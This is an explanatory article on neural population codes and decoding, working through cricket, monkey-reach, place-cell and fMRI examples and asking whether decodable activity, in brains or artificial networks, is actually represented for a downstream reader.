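# Decoding and neural representation: whether brain activity and network activations need a reader to have meaning

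## What is a population code, and what does decoding it mean?

In a population code, many neurons together carry information about one quantity, such as the direction of a reach, the tilt of a line or the position of a rat in a room. Each neuron responds to a wide range of values, so its activity alone rarely identifies the current value, but the pattern across many neurons can identify it quite closely. Neuroscientists have found such codes near the senses, near the muscles and at many stages in between. They have also developed methods for decoding, which means estimating the quantity from the recorded activity, and engineers now use these methods to control prostheses for movement and communication.

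It is less clear what successful decoding shows about the brain itself. A researcher may be able to compute the direction of a monkey's reach from the activity of its neurons even if nothing in the monkey performs that computation. If no other part of the brain responded to those neurons, their activity might not represent a direction, or anything else. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, where researchers decode internal activity with much the same tools.

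### From one neuron to many

A neuron's output is a series of brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second, which experimenters often count over a few hundred milliseconds while a stimulus is present, as Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2000), in *Information Processing with Population Codes*, do. If an experimenter presents many values of a stimulus and plots the neuron's average rate against them, the result is the neuron's tuning curve. The value at the peak is the neuron's preferred value, or its preferred direction where the quantity is a direction. (The word "preferred" is only a label for the peak.)

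The cricket offers an unusually small example. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, describe four neurons whose rates depend on the direction of an air current, such as a nearby predator might cause. Each tuning curve is close to a cosine with the negative half cut off:

f(s) = r_max × cos(s − s_a) where the cosine is positive, and 0 elsewhere.

Here s is the wind direction, s_a is the preferred direction of cell a, and r_max is the highest rate, about 40 spikes per second. The four preferred directions lie near 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. A wind at 60° therefore produces average rates of about 39, 10, 0 and 0.

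These curves are broad, so a single cell's firing rate is ambiguous. Suppose the 45° cell fires at 20 spikes per second, half its maximum. The cosine equals one half at 60° on either side of the peak, so the wind could be at 105° or 345°. The neighbouring cells distinguish the two directions. At 105°, the 135° cell fires at about 35 spikes per second and the 315° cell is silent; at 345°, these rates are reversed.

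Noise is the other reason to consider neurons together. A neuron does not produce the same number of spikes each time a stimulus is repeated. A Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, is a common and fairly good approximation of the spike count. A cell with an average rate of 20 spikes per second produces five spikes on average in a quarter of a second, but the count falls between three and seven on only about three presentations in four. An observer who inferred the wind direction from that count alone would place the wind 73° from the cell's preferred direction after three spikes and 46° away after seven. The same problem occurs outside crickets. Recordings in *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* showed that even neurons strongly tuned to one stimulus size varied across repeats of that stimulus. Pooling many neurons reduces the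 error, but by how much depends on whether their noise is shared.

What a neuron contributes to a population code depends on the noise in its responses and on which stimuli are being distinguished, so it can't be determined from the neuron's preferred value alone. Butts and Goldman (2006) showed this in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*. Near the peak the tuning curve is flat, so a small change in the stimulus hardly changes the firing rate, while on the steep flanks the same change has a large effect. In their calculation for a typical bell-shaped curve with little noise, the neuron's responses were most informative about stimuli 37° away from the peak. With four times as much noise, the most informative point moved to the peak itself.

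In many brain areas far from the senses, tuning to one variable doesn't describe even a single neuron well. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, review neurons with mixed selectivity. The firing rates of these neurons depend on nonlinear combinations of variables such as the stimulus, the remembered item and the choice, and this dependence can change within a trial. Electrodes can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, which makes it natural to study their joint pattern of activity.

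### The activity vector and the represented vector

That joint pattern is an activity vector, an ordered list of numbers with one entry for each neuron's firing rate at a given moment. For the cricket in a wind at 60°, the vector is, on average, (39, 10, 0, 0).

The wind direction is also a vector, so it is easy to confuse with the activity vector. An arrow of length one pointing at 60° has the coordinates (0.5, 0.87). This is the represented vector, the quantity in the world that the activity is said to stand for. It has two entries because the ground has two dimensions, and it would still have two if the cricket had a thousand such neurons, although the activity vector would then have a thousand. Each axis of the activity vector is the firing rate of one neuron, while each axis of the represented vector is a direction in space. "Finding a vector in motor cortex" could refer to either one.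 Since every population has an activity vector, the finding is substantial only if it means that the activity stands for an arrow in space.

The experimenter also chooses the represented quantity, which the recording does not specify. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a person who looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. The experimenter picks a feature of interest, such as the apple's ripeness, and measures a neural response. If ripe apples in the experiment happen to be red, a response that depends only on colour will look like a response to ripeness, and the firing rates alone will not reveal the error.

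### Encoding and decoding

Encoding is the mapping from the quantity to the activity. Because of noise, a given s does not fix a single r, so the mapping takes the form of a probability distribution, p(r|s): the probability of the activity vector r when the quantity has the value s. If the noise in the four cricket cells is independent, the distribution is a product of four factors, one per cell,

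p(r|s) = p(r₁|s) × p(r₂|s) × p(r₃|s) × p(r₄|s),

and each factor is a Poisson probability whose mean comes from that cell's tuning curve.

Decoding goes the other way, from r to s. A decoder is any rule that takes r and returns an estimate of s, usually written ŝ. It can only be an estimate because different wind directions can produce the same spikes. Suppose that in a quarter of a second the 45° cell fires nine spikes, the 135° cell three, and the others none. The probability of this outcome is about 0.028 if the wind is at 60° and about 0.018 if it is at 75°, so 60° is the better guess of the two, but 75° remains plausible. Researchers have devised many decoding rules. One of the oldest, the population vector, adds up the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by that neuron's firing rate.

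These definitions don't require the animal to decode anything. In their 2003 review, Pouget and colleagues write that decoding "is not an essential neurobiological operation", because the brain almost never has a reason to extract the stimulus value explicitly. Neural computations take one population code and produce another. A cricket fleeing from a gust needs to contract the right muscles in the right order, which its nervous system can do without extracting the number 60.

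Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) argue in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* that a decoding model would ideally describe the process that reads the activity, and so would predict the responses of later brain areas or the animal's behaviour. In the apple example, it would predict the decision to eat from r. In practice, most decoders invert the encoding and estimate s from r. They can show what information is present and in what format, but not how the brain uses it.

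### Three things called a decoder

The word "decoder" has at least three uses in this literature, and many arguments slide between them.

"Decoder" most commonly means a researcher's algorithm, which runs on a computer outside the animal and has usually been fitted to recordings in which the true value of s was known. Its accuracy is evidence about the recorded neurons, but not evidence that anything inside the animal works the same way.

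Modellers also apply the word to the effect of synapses, the connections through which the activity of one set of neurons changes the activity of the next. To a first approximation a downstream neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs,

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N,

where each weight w is the strength of one connection. A linear readout in a researcher's software has exactly this form, which is the main reason for thinking that a variable open to linear decoding is also open to the next neurons. *Unraveling Functional Diversity of Cortical Synaptic Architecture*, a modelling study of the visual cortex, takes the parallel literally and derives the best decoding weights for a population of readout neurons. But the resemblance is in the form of the computation. The actual weights in a brain may be quite different from the ones a researcher would fit, and the sum need not be an estimate of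 anything the researcher had in mind.

Philosophers are concerned with something different, the reader of a signal, which they call its consumer. The chapter *Teleosemantics* explains this idea, which goes back to Ruth Millikan, using monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. On this account, the hearers' behaviour determines what each call represents, so the leopard alarm is true when running into a tree is the right thing to do. The account therefore allows for error, since a leopard alarm given when no leopard is around is false even if every monkey responds in the usual way.

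Not every philosopher gives the consumer this role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), teleological theories ground content in biological functions, which may belong to the systems that produce a state as well as to those that use it. The entry also distinguishes the question of why a state represents anything at all from the question of why it represents one thing rather than another.

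A household thermostat shows what happens when people mix up these senses. In an example from *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016), a temperature gauge controls the current in a wire, and a heater at the other end responds. In the ordinary design, the heater runs while current flows. In another, each pulse of current turns the heater on if it is off and off if it is on. The same pulse has different effects in the two designs, so someone who measures only the wire cannot know what the current does in the system.

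Now suppose that the wire passes through a damp wall and the strength of the current drifts slightly with the humidity, but the heater responds only to whether current flows. An engineer with a sensitive meter computes the humidity from the current and says that the wire carries information about humidity. A colleague who has traced the circuit disagrees, because humidity makes no difference to the heater. Both are right, because she is describing what an observer can compute from the current, while he is describing what the current does to the heater.

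Then somebody leaves a candle under the gauge. The current stops, the heater goes off and the room grows cold. The current still follows the temperature at the gauge, and the heater still follows the current, so neither engineer has measured anything that would justify calling the signal wrong. That judgment requires a view about what the signal is for, which the philosophers' account is meant to supply.

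Neuroscientists disagree about whether information has to be defined relative to a receiver. de-Wit and colleagues argue that their field treats the experimenter as the receiver when it should study the cortex as the receiver, and they deny that there is any objective information in the brain. Pohl and colleagues, by contrast, measure how much a response reveals about a feature by the mutual information between the two, a statistical quantity that can be defined without naming a receiver. Part of this disagreement is only about how to use the word "information", but there is also a real question about which measurements bear on how the brain works. *Neural coding*, a reply to critics in a debate over the code metaphor, uses the phrase "information for whom?" to summarize the worry.

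The difference between a researcher's decoder and the animal's own readout can also show up in data. In some brain areas, the tuning of individual neurons shifts over days while the animal performs its task as well as ever. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* reports that a decoder fitted on one day then does substantially worse on later days. The code has decayed for the researcher's algorithm, but the stable behaviour suggests that whatever readout the animal relies on still works. The paper suggests that neurons might become more or less excitable while their connections stay the same, but its support for this explanation comes from simulation.

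Mostly the same vocabulary applies to artificial neural networks. A typical network has layers of simple units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The activations of a layer's units form an activity vector, which later layers receive. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that computer scientists commonly call this vector a representation of the network's input, whether or not the information in it is usable or used. A probe is a small decoder that a researcher trains on these activations, so it corresponds to the algorithm on the neuroscientist's computer. The later layers correspond to the downstream neurons, and what they compute from the vector may have little to do with what the probe finds there.

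Brains and artificial networks both raise three questions. The first is what an observer can decode from a pattern of activity, which recordings and statistics can answer. The second is what the later parts of the system read from that pattern. This is a question about causes, so answering it generally requires changing the activity and observing what follows. The third is whether the pattern means anything if nothing reads it. Experiments alone will not settle this, because people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about what it takes for one thing to stand for another.

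## How is a vector recovered from firing rates?

### Four neurons in the cricket

With only four neurons, the cricket's wind direction can be decoded by hand. Take the earlier example of nine spikes from the 45° cell and three from the 135° cell in a quarter of a second. These are rates of 36 and 12 spikes per second, or 0.9 and 0.3 of the maximum rate of 40. To form the population vector, draw an arrow in each cell's preferred direction, make its length equal to that fraction, and add the arrows:

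0.9 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.3 × (−0.71, 0.71) = (0.42, 0.85).

The sum points to 63.4°. If the wind was at 60°, the estimate is wrong by 3.4°. One fewer spike from the 135° cell would have moved the estimate to 57.5°. The exact average rates for a 60° wind would give 60°.

Dayan and Abbott explain in *Theoretical Neuroscience* why such a simple sum works. The cosine of the angle between two arrows of length one is the length of the shadow that one casts on the line of the other. A cell with a cosine tuning curve therefore fires, on average, in proportion to the wind arrow's shadow on the cell's preferred direction. Any arrow in a plane is the sum of its shadows on two perpendicular axes, and the cricket's preferred directions lie along two such axes. Because a firing rate cannot be negative, the cricket needs one cell for each end of each axis, or four in total. The leech detects the direction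 of a touch on its body with four neurons arranged in almost the same way.

Dayan and Abbott estimate the typical error using simulated responses whose averages and variability match recordings from real crickets. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is around 6° for most wind directions and lower at the four preferred directions. At a preferred direction, the cell firing at its peak adds little precision. Most of the precision comes from its two neighbours, which are just starting to fire, where their tuning curves are steepest.

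### Reaching movements in monkeys

The population vector is best known from research on the motor cortex, a brain region closely involved in voluntary movement. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz gave a full account of the method for three-dimensional reaches in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets* (1988), two years after their first report.

In the 1986 experiment, a rhesus monkey held down a button in front of it at shoulder height and then reached 12.5 cm to whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The eight directions sampled three-dimensional space at roughly equal angles. The researchers studied 282 neurons, and measured each one's firing rate from the appearance of the target to the end of the movement. They then fitted a cosine tuning curve,

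d(M) = b + k cos θ,

where d(M) is the rate for a movement in direction M, θ is the angle between M and the neuron's preferred direction, b is a baseline rate, and k is the size of the change with direction. The curve fitted 224 of the neurons. Of the rest, 41 showed no significant difference between directions, and 17 varied with direction in some other way.

Only the 224 went into the population vector,

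P(M) = Σ (dᵢ(M) − bᵢ) Cᵢ,

in which Cᵢ is an arrow of length one in the preferred direction of neuron i. Subtracting the baseline means that a neuron firing below it contributes an arrow pointing away from its preferred direction. Across the eight movements, the population vector missed the direction of the reach by 15.8° on average, with a range from 7.2° to 21.9°.

To judge how much of such an error might be due to chance, the researchers recomputed the vector many times from resampled data that reflected each neuron's variation from trial to trial. They drew a cone around the population vector wide enough to hold 95% of the recomputed vectors. The actual movement generally fell inside the cone.

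The 1988 paper combined separate recordings of 475 neurons from two monkeys performing the same task. Georgopoulos and colleagues also computed the vector in 20-millisecond steps, and in the example they show, it pointed in the direction of the reach 160 milliseconds before the hand moved. More neurons made the vector steadier. Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, reanalysed the published figures and found that the width of the cone fell almost exactly with the square root of the number of neurons, so halving the width takes four times as many neurons.

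But adding neurons does not remove every kind of error. In the 1988 data, the population vector missed the movement by an average of 14.6°, while the cone extended an average of only 10.6° from its axis. Random variation is too small to explain the whole miss, so part of it must be systematic.

Georgopoulos and colleagues proved that the recovered direction is exactly right if three conditions hold: the tuning curves are symmetric around the preferred direction, the preferred directions are spread evenly through space, and features such as b and k do not depend on the preferred direction. Their neurons met these conditions only approximately. The second condition causes problems most often.

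### When preferred directions are unevenly spread

Consider three neurons with perfect cosine tuning and no noise, which prefer 0°, 45° and 90°. For a movement at 0°, their rates relative to baseline are cos 0° = 1, cos 45° = 0.71 and cos 90° = 0. The population vector is

1 × (1, 0) + 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 0.5),

which points to 18.4°. All three neurons have responded exactly as their tuning curves predict, and the estimate is still wrong. The 45° neuron pulls the sum upwards, and there is no neuron at −45° to pull it back.

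Least squares avoids the error by asking a different question, namely which movement (x, y) would have produced rates closest to the observed ones. It minimises

Σ (rᵢ − cᵢ·v)²,

where v is the unknown arrow, cᵢ is the preferred direction of neuron i, and cᵢ·v is the rate that v would produce. Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives two equations:

1.5x + 0.5y = 1.5
0.5x + 1.5y = 0.5.

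The solution is x = 1 and y = 0, a movement at exactly 0°. The numbers on the right are the components of the population vector. The coefficients on the left depend on how the preferred directions overlap, and solving the equations removes the resulting distortion. If the preferred directions were spread evenly around the circle, each equation would contain only one unknown, with the same coefficient in both. The population vector would then point in the right direction, though its length would still be wrong.

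This also explains most of the 14.6° in the monkey data. Georgopoulos and colleagues calculated that figure from the rates their fitted cosine curves predicted, so the rates contained no noise. Least squares would have recovered the movements almost perfectly from the same rates, with a small error only because the researchers set negative predicted rates to zero.

The correction changes what each neuron contributes. In the three-neuron example, solving the equations amounts to replacing the 0° neuron's preferred direction with an arrow at −18.4°. A neuron can count towards a direction other than its preferred one because a preferred direction is only a correlation with the neuron's firing rate.

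Zhang and colleagues make this point with two imaginary motor neurons. One pushes the arm towards 0° and the other towards 45°. Their activity varies independently, and the movement is the sum of the two pushes. An experimenter who plotted the first neuron's activity against the direction of movement would find a preferred direction of −45°, at right angles to the second neuron's push. A neuron's preferred direction matches its push only when the two pushes are perpendicular.

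Real neurons are noisy, and the optimal linear estimator, introduced in 1994, takes this into account. It is still a weighted sum, v̂ = Σ rᵢdᵢ, but the arrows dᵢ are now the ones that make the average squared distance between v̂ and the true v as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to each dᵢ to zero gives one equation per neuron,

Σⱼ ⟨rᵢrⱼ⟩ dⱼ = ⟨rᵢv⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over all movements and repetitions. The right-hand side measures how neuron i's rate goes with the vector, and the left-hand side corrects for what the neuron shares with the others. Noise enters through the terms with i = j, where it inflates the average squared rate and so reduces the weight of an unreliable neuron.

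Without noise, this estimator also returns 0° for the three neurons. If each neuron has independent noise with a variance as large as the variance its tuning produces over movements in all directions, the estimator's average answer for a movement at 0° becomes (0.58, 0.08), which points to about 8°. As the noise grows, this direction moves towards the population vector's 18.4°. Fully correcting the bias would amplify the noise, so when the neurons are very noisy, accepting some bias gives a smaller overall error.

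A linear decoder can also fail because the assumed tuning curve is wrong. In *Decoding arm speed during reaching*, Inoue, Mao and colleagues (2018) found that many neurons in the monkey motor cortex fire more during fast movements in any direction, on top of their usual cosine tuning for direction. They simulated 36 such neurons and decoded them with a version of the optimal linear estimator based on cosine tuning for direction alone. When the preferred directions were evenly spread, the decoded paths were straight and accurate because the extra contributions from speed cancelled. When more of the neurons preferred leftward movements, the paths bent and overshot the targets on the left. The paths became straight again when the researchers fitted the weights directly to the observed velocity, without first fitting a tuning curve to each neuron.

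### Decoding with probabilities

None of these sums uses the full encoding distribution, p(r|s). Maximum likelihood does, and takes as its estimate the value of s that makes the observed activity most probable. For independent Poisson neurons with tuning curves f_a(s) and spike counts n_a over a time T, multiplying the individual probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

ln p(n|s) = Σ n_a ln f_a(s) − T Σ f_a(s) + a constant.

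The first term adds up the logarithms of the tuning curves, each multiplied by that neuron's spike count. The second is the total number of spikes expected from the population. In a large population with evenly spaced tuning curves, this total hardly depends on s, so researchers often drop it. It matters in the cricket, because the four cells together produce about 40 spikes per second for a wind at 45° and 57 for a wind at 90°. With both terms included, the nine and three spikes from the example give a maximum at 62.8°.

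The logarithm gives unlikely spikes a large influence on the estimate. In the idealised cricket code, the 135° cell never fires for a wind at 45° or below, so a single spike from it excludes all those directions. This makes decoding efficient if the model is right but risky if it is wrong. Dayan and Abbott illustrate the risk with neurons that have Gaussian (bell-shaped) tuning curves of equal width. For these neurons, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the average of their preferred values, weighted by spike count. If neurons preferring −1, 0 and 1 fire two, five and three spikes, the estimate is 0.1. One stray spike from a neuron that prefers 5 would move it to 0.55.

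Bayesian decoding also uses what was known before the spikes arrived. It starts with a prior, p(s), the probability of each value of s in the situation at hand, and combines it with the evidence by Bayes' rule:

p(s|r) = p(r|s) p(s) / p(r).

The result, called the posterior, is a probability distribution over s. To reduce it to one number, the researcher has to decide how heavily to penalize different errors. The best estimate is the posterior's mean if the penalty is the squared error, and its median if the penalty is the absolute error.

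For the cricket's nine and three spikes, with all wind directions equally likely beforehand, the posterior mean is 68.6°. This is well above the maximum-likelihood estimate because the posterior drops to zero at 45° on one side but has a long tail extending beyond 90° on the other. Here the mean is further from the true 60° than the other estimates, but over many winds and responses, no other estimate would have a smaller average squared error, provided the prior and the noise model are correct.

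### How the decoders compare

The table applies the four methods to the same quarter-second of cricket activity.

| Decoder | What it requires | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Population vector | Preferred directions, and a baseline or maximum rate for each neuron | 63.4° |
| Optimal linear estimator | Average products of the rates with one another and with the vector | 63.4° |
| Maximum likelihood | Full tuning curves and the noise distribution | 62.8° |
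| Bayesian mean | Full tuning curves, the noise distribution and a prior | 68.6° |

The first two agree because the cricket's four cells are arranged symmetrically. The optimal linear estimator therefore has no overlap to correct and changes only the vector's length.

In simulations of the cricket, Dayan and Abbott report slightly smaller errors for two more elaborate methods, maximum likelihood and the Bayesian mean, than for the population vector. The Bayesian mean has the smallest average error across all wind directions. Pouget and colleagues obtain the same ranking with Poisson noise, although the population vector does better for some wind directions.

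There is not much room for improvement. A result called the Cramér–Rao bound limits the precision of every unbiased decoder, meaning one whose estimates are right on average. For independent Poisson neurons the variance of the estimate cannot be less than

1 / (T Σ f_a′(s)² / f_a(s)),

where f_a′(s) is the slope of the tuning curve. For a wind at 60° and a quarter of a second of spikes, this gives a standard deviation of about 9.5°. The population vector's is about 10°. (Both exceed the 6° in Dayan and Abbott's simulation, which used the variability measured in real crickets rather than Poisson noise over so short a time.)

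The choice of decoder matters far more when the code is less regular. Zhang and colleagues decoded the position of rats running through mazes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. For the first rat, with 25 cells and one-second windows, a version of the population vector that averages the cells' preferred places had an average error of about 31 cm, compared with about 19 cm for a Bayesian decoder that chose the most probable position. The Bayesian decoder's error fell to 7 cm when it also used its previous estimate to rule out implausible jumps.

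If two cells with preferred places on opposite sides of the maze fired together, the averaging method could estimate a position in the middle, where there was no track. The Bayesian decoder could not produce this error because its prior gave no probability to places the rat never visited. Some of its advantage therefore came from information about the maze and the rat's movements that was not in the spikes.

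The population vector is itself a family of decoders. Georgopoulos and colleagues tried twelve ways of turning a neuron's firing rate into the length of its arrow. With the same 475 neurons and eight movements, the average error ranged from 9.8° to 34.9°. The worst results came from using firing rates without subtracting a baseline. When the baseline is left in, it adds the same arrow to the sum for every movement, and these arrows don't cancel across neurons if the preferred directions are unevenly spread.

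Treating the population vector as a property of the neurons can therefore be misleading. Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues write in *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* that neural representations frequently rely on "population vector coding", which gives the activity the name of one decoder. The three neurons that prefer 0°, 45° and 90° had an activity vector of (1, 0.71, 0). Adding their preferred directions turns it into an arrow at 18.4°, while least squares turns it into an arrow at 0°. Least squares gives the right answer because a movement at 0° would have produced that activity, but knowing that requires the tuning curves as well as the activity.

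## Does decoding a variable show that the brain represents it?

Neuroscientists often assume that if they can decode some information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the decoder's dictum in *Decoding the Brain*. They argue that it is false, even if representation only requires an internal state to carry information and to play a role in the system because of that information.

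### The dictum and its premises

Most of the examples come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* estimates that a voxel 3 mm on each side contains about 630,000 neurons. In a simple experiment, participants view striped patterns at two different tilts. The researchers treat the responses of the voxels in one region as an activity vector and train a linear classifier on these vectors. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the entries and picks one tilt if the sum exceeds a threshold and the other if it doesn't. If it labels new trials more accurately than chance, the researchers have decoded the tilt. Researchers call this method multivariate pattern analysis.

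The argument for the dictum starts from two claims that Ritchie and colleagues accept. Pattern analysis can reveal information latent in neural activity, and any population code must be decodable, since otherwise it would not be a code. But it doesn't follow that everything decodable belongs to a code, so defenders of the dictum need two more premises. The first, which Ritchie and colleagues are also willing to grant, is that a state represents what it carries information about, provided the information is in a form the system can use. The second is that a linear classifier resembles the brain's own decoding closely enough to stand in for it. If it does, whatever the classifier can extract is in a form the brain can use, and the dictum follows.

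Ritchie and colleagues reject the premise that decoding a variable shows that the brain represents it. Most researchers already agree that decoding with a powerful nonlinear classifier proves little, because the classifier can extract almost any feature from activity that carries the information in some form. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers, which are supposed to be safer, are also "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between the conditions that a weighted sum can pick up, whether or not the brain uses it.

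The primary visual cortex, V1, is a good test of the dictum because its neurons are well understood. Many of them prefer a particular tilt, and neurons with similar preferences lie together in columns. Linear classifiers easily decode tilt from fMRI of V1, even though the voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns. Researchers disagree about where the decodable signal comes from. Each voxel might contain slightly more neurons of one preference than another, or the signal could reflect a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. V1 does represent tilt, so the dictum is correct here, but the signal that makes decoding possible may not come from the columns.

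Decoding points to the wrong region for visual motion. Most neurons in area MT are tuned to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet in one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT and its neighbours. A direction-related bias present in V1 but absent from MT appears to explain the difference.

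Failure to decode a variable is also unreliable evidence that the brain does not represent it. In monkeys, single neurons in the anterior face patches, small regions that respond to faces, carry strong information about whose face the animal is seeing, but classifiers could not recover identity from fMRI of the same regions. Gessell and colleagues list several possible reasons for such a null result. The stimuli may be unsuitable (for example, still pictures where moving ones would have worked), the classifier may be too simple, or the responses of neurons with different preferences may cancel out within a voxel.

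Much of this evidence concerns fMRI, and some of the problems would disappear if researchers recorded directly from neurons. But a linear decoder fitted to single neurons would still use whatever differences it could find.

### Hand direction or muscles?

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, reported that the population vector, computed from the firing of single neurons in the motor cortex, predicted the direction of a monkey's reach. Some researchers concluded that the motor cortex codes hand movement in the coordinates of external space. Sanger (1994), in *Theoretical Considerations for the Analysis of Population Coding in Motor Cortex*, argued that the population vector adds nothing to two simpler findings, that the neurons' firing varies with the direction of the hand and that their preferred directions are spread widely. Given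 those findings, the population vector mathematically must predict the direction of the reach.

The three neurons from the earlier example, which prefer 0°, 45° and 90°, show why. Least squares recovers the horizontal component of a movement, x, by giving their rates the weights 0.75, 0.35 and −0.25, and the vertical component, y, with the weights −0.25, 0.35 and 0.75. Adding the two sets gives 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5, which recover x + y. This sum might be the amount by which a diagonal muscle shortens. All three readouts are exact, so the same activity supports a decoder for hand position, muscle length, or any other quantity that is a weighted sum of x and y. Over small movements, joint angles and muscle lengths are approximately such sums.

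The population vector requires slightly more than least squares does, but less than the even spread of preferred directions that Georgopoulos and colleagues had assumed. According to Sanger, Mussa-Ivaldi showed in 1988 that for movements in a plane, it is enough that the preferred directions are no more concentrated along one axis than another. Sanger's own condition for three dimensions, which many collections of neurons would meet, is that the three components of the preferred directions are uncorrelated across the population and equally variable.

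Cosine tuning is also less informative than it looks. Sanger showed that the standard analysis will find it in large classes of arbitrary response functions. For example, a neuron tested with movements in eight evenly spaced directions might fire at 40 spikes per second at 0° and be silent for the other seven. The best-fitting cosine, 5 + 10 cos θ, peaks at 15 spikes per second and accounts for only 29% of the variation across directions. With enough repetitions, the neuron would still pass a significance test for cosine tuning, with a preferred direction of 0°.

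Suppose, then, that the neurons control muscles and nothing in the cortex computes the direction of the hand. If a muscle pulls the hand in direction u, its activity during a reach in direction M is roughly proportional to u·M, the cosine of the angle between the two. A neuron that drives several muscles with strengths w₁, w₂ and so on will have a firing rate that varies with

w₁(u₁·M) + w₂(u₂·M) + … = (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …)·M.

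This is a cosine tuning curve for hand direction. If a neuron drives one muscle that pulls towards 0° and another that pulls towards 90°, and drives the first twice as strongly, its preferred direction will be about 27°, although neither muscle pulls that way.

Muscle mechanics can explain a correlation with the hand's speed as well. A muscle generates less force when it is shortening quickly, and less when it is already short, so the nervous system has to compensate:

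activation ≈ force needed + b × speed of shortening + k × amount of shortening.

Midway through a smooth reach, the hand stops accelerating and starts to slow down. At that moment, moving it takes almost no net force, but the muscles are shortening at close to their highest speed and still need activation. The activity of neurons that send only muscle commands will therefore correlate with hand velocity.

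People who think the motor cortex codes direction have several replies. One is that the population vector works widely. *Cortical Populations and Behaviour*, a review of the method, lists the cerebellum, the premotor cortex and two parietal areas among the places where it had succeeded, and reports that researchers had extended it from physical space to the coding of faces. But if Sanger is right, the method should succeed wherever neurons are broadly tuned and their preferences are well spread. Another reply is that the vector points the right way before the hand moves, but this doesn't help much, since muscle commands also precede movement.

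A better but still inconclusive reply appeals to reaches from different starting positions. The preferred directions of individual neurons shift when the starting position changes, yet the population vector still predicts the direction of the hand, as it would if the neurons had a stable code for direction in space. But the researchers calculated the vector from the preferred directions measured at each starting position, so it would still predict the hand's direction if those preferred directions remained well spread. The shifts are easier to explain if the neurons control muscles, because the same hand movement requires different muscles when the arm starts somewhere else.

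Morrow, Jordan and Miller defined a preferred direction in "muscle space", based on how closely a neuron's firing resembles the activity of each muscle, and applied it to motor cortex neurons from three monkeys. A neuron can thus have a preferred direction in muscle space or in external space, and finding one does not prove that the motor cortex codes muscles or external direction. When monkeys push with the wrist in two different hand postures, the activity of motor cortex neurons fits a frame of reference somewhere between external space and the muscles, while the activity of spinal cord neurons already fits that of the muscles. On this evidence, the motor cortex does not simply code external space or muscles.

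Sanger still thought it important that large populations of neurons respond predictably to hand movement and that their preferred directions are spread almost evenly in ordinary space. Researchers would learn more about the code from an uneven spread in some other coordinate system, or from a spread that changed with experience. He also asked why the cortex would need more than 486 roughly linear neurons to specify three numbers.

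### Decoding one code from another

Hand coordinates and muscle coordinates can stand in for each other because they are systematically related. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018), in *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, demonstrated the general problem with a simulation in which they knew the true code. They wrote each number from 0 to 99,999 in binary, as a string of 17 zeros and ones. These strings served as the simulated brain activity, and the five decimal digits of each number served as features that a researcher might think the brain uses.

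They fitted linear regressions on 90% of the numbers to predict each binary digit from the five decimal digits. For each remaining number, they predicted the binary string and ranked the true strings by how close they were to the prediction. On average, the correct string was closer than 70% of the others, compared with 50% by chance. The binary strings contain no decimal digits, but a researcher who reasoned in the usual way would conclude from this result that the "brain" represents numbers by their decimal digits.

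The prediction works because both codes track the size of the number. Every number from 65,536 upwards in this range has a 1 in the leading binary place, so the leading decimal digit predicts it well. The last binary digit depends on whether the number is odd, which a linear regression on the decimal digits hardly captures. In a second simulation, Popov and colleagues related two systems for describing colours and again achieved high accuracy, but the predicted colours differed systematically from the true ones. The pattern of errors can therefore reveal a mismatch even when overall accuracy is high. They recommend comparing rival sets of features and checking how much of the predictable variation the best set leaves unexplained. This can eliminate bad candidates, although the best set may still be only similar to the real code.

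Categories can be confounded in the same way as the redness and ripeness of apples. In an example from Gessell and colleagues, all the living things in a set of pictures are small and all the non-living things are large, so a classifier can decode either distinction equally well from the same data. A similar problem arose with an influential fMRI experiment from 2001, in which researchers decoded categories such as faces, cats and bottles from part of the visual cortex. Later experiments found that activity there also varied with an object's real-world size and whether it was animate.

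The obvious remedy is another experiment, with large living things and small non-living ones. Gessell and colleagues agree that this is the right step, but object that some further category might always fit the new data equally well. In that general form, the objection applies to almost any scientific hypothesis, so it gives little reason to distrust pattern analysis in particular. It is more convincing as a practical warning, because experimenters often use a few dozen pictures that differ in many ways at once.

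Their objection about misrepresentation is harder to answer with more data. Suppose the classifier puts a cow among the non-living things. If the pattern represents living things, the brain may have mistaken the cow for something lifeless, but if it represents small things, the brain has correctly represented the cow as large. The classifier may also have mislabelled a cow that the participant recognised. Its output alone does not distinguish these cases.

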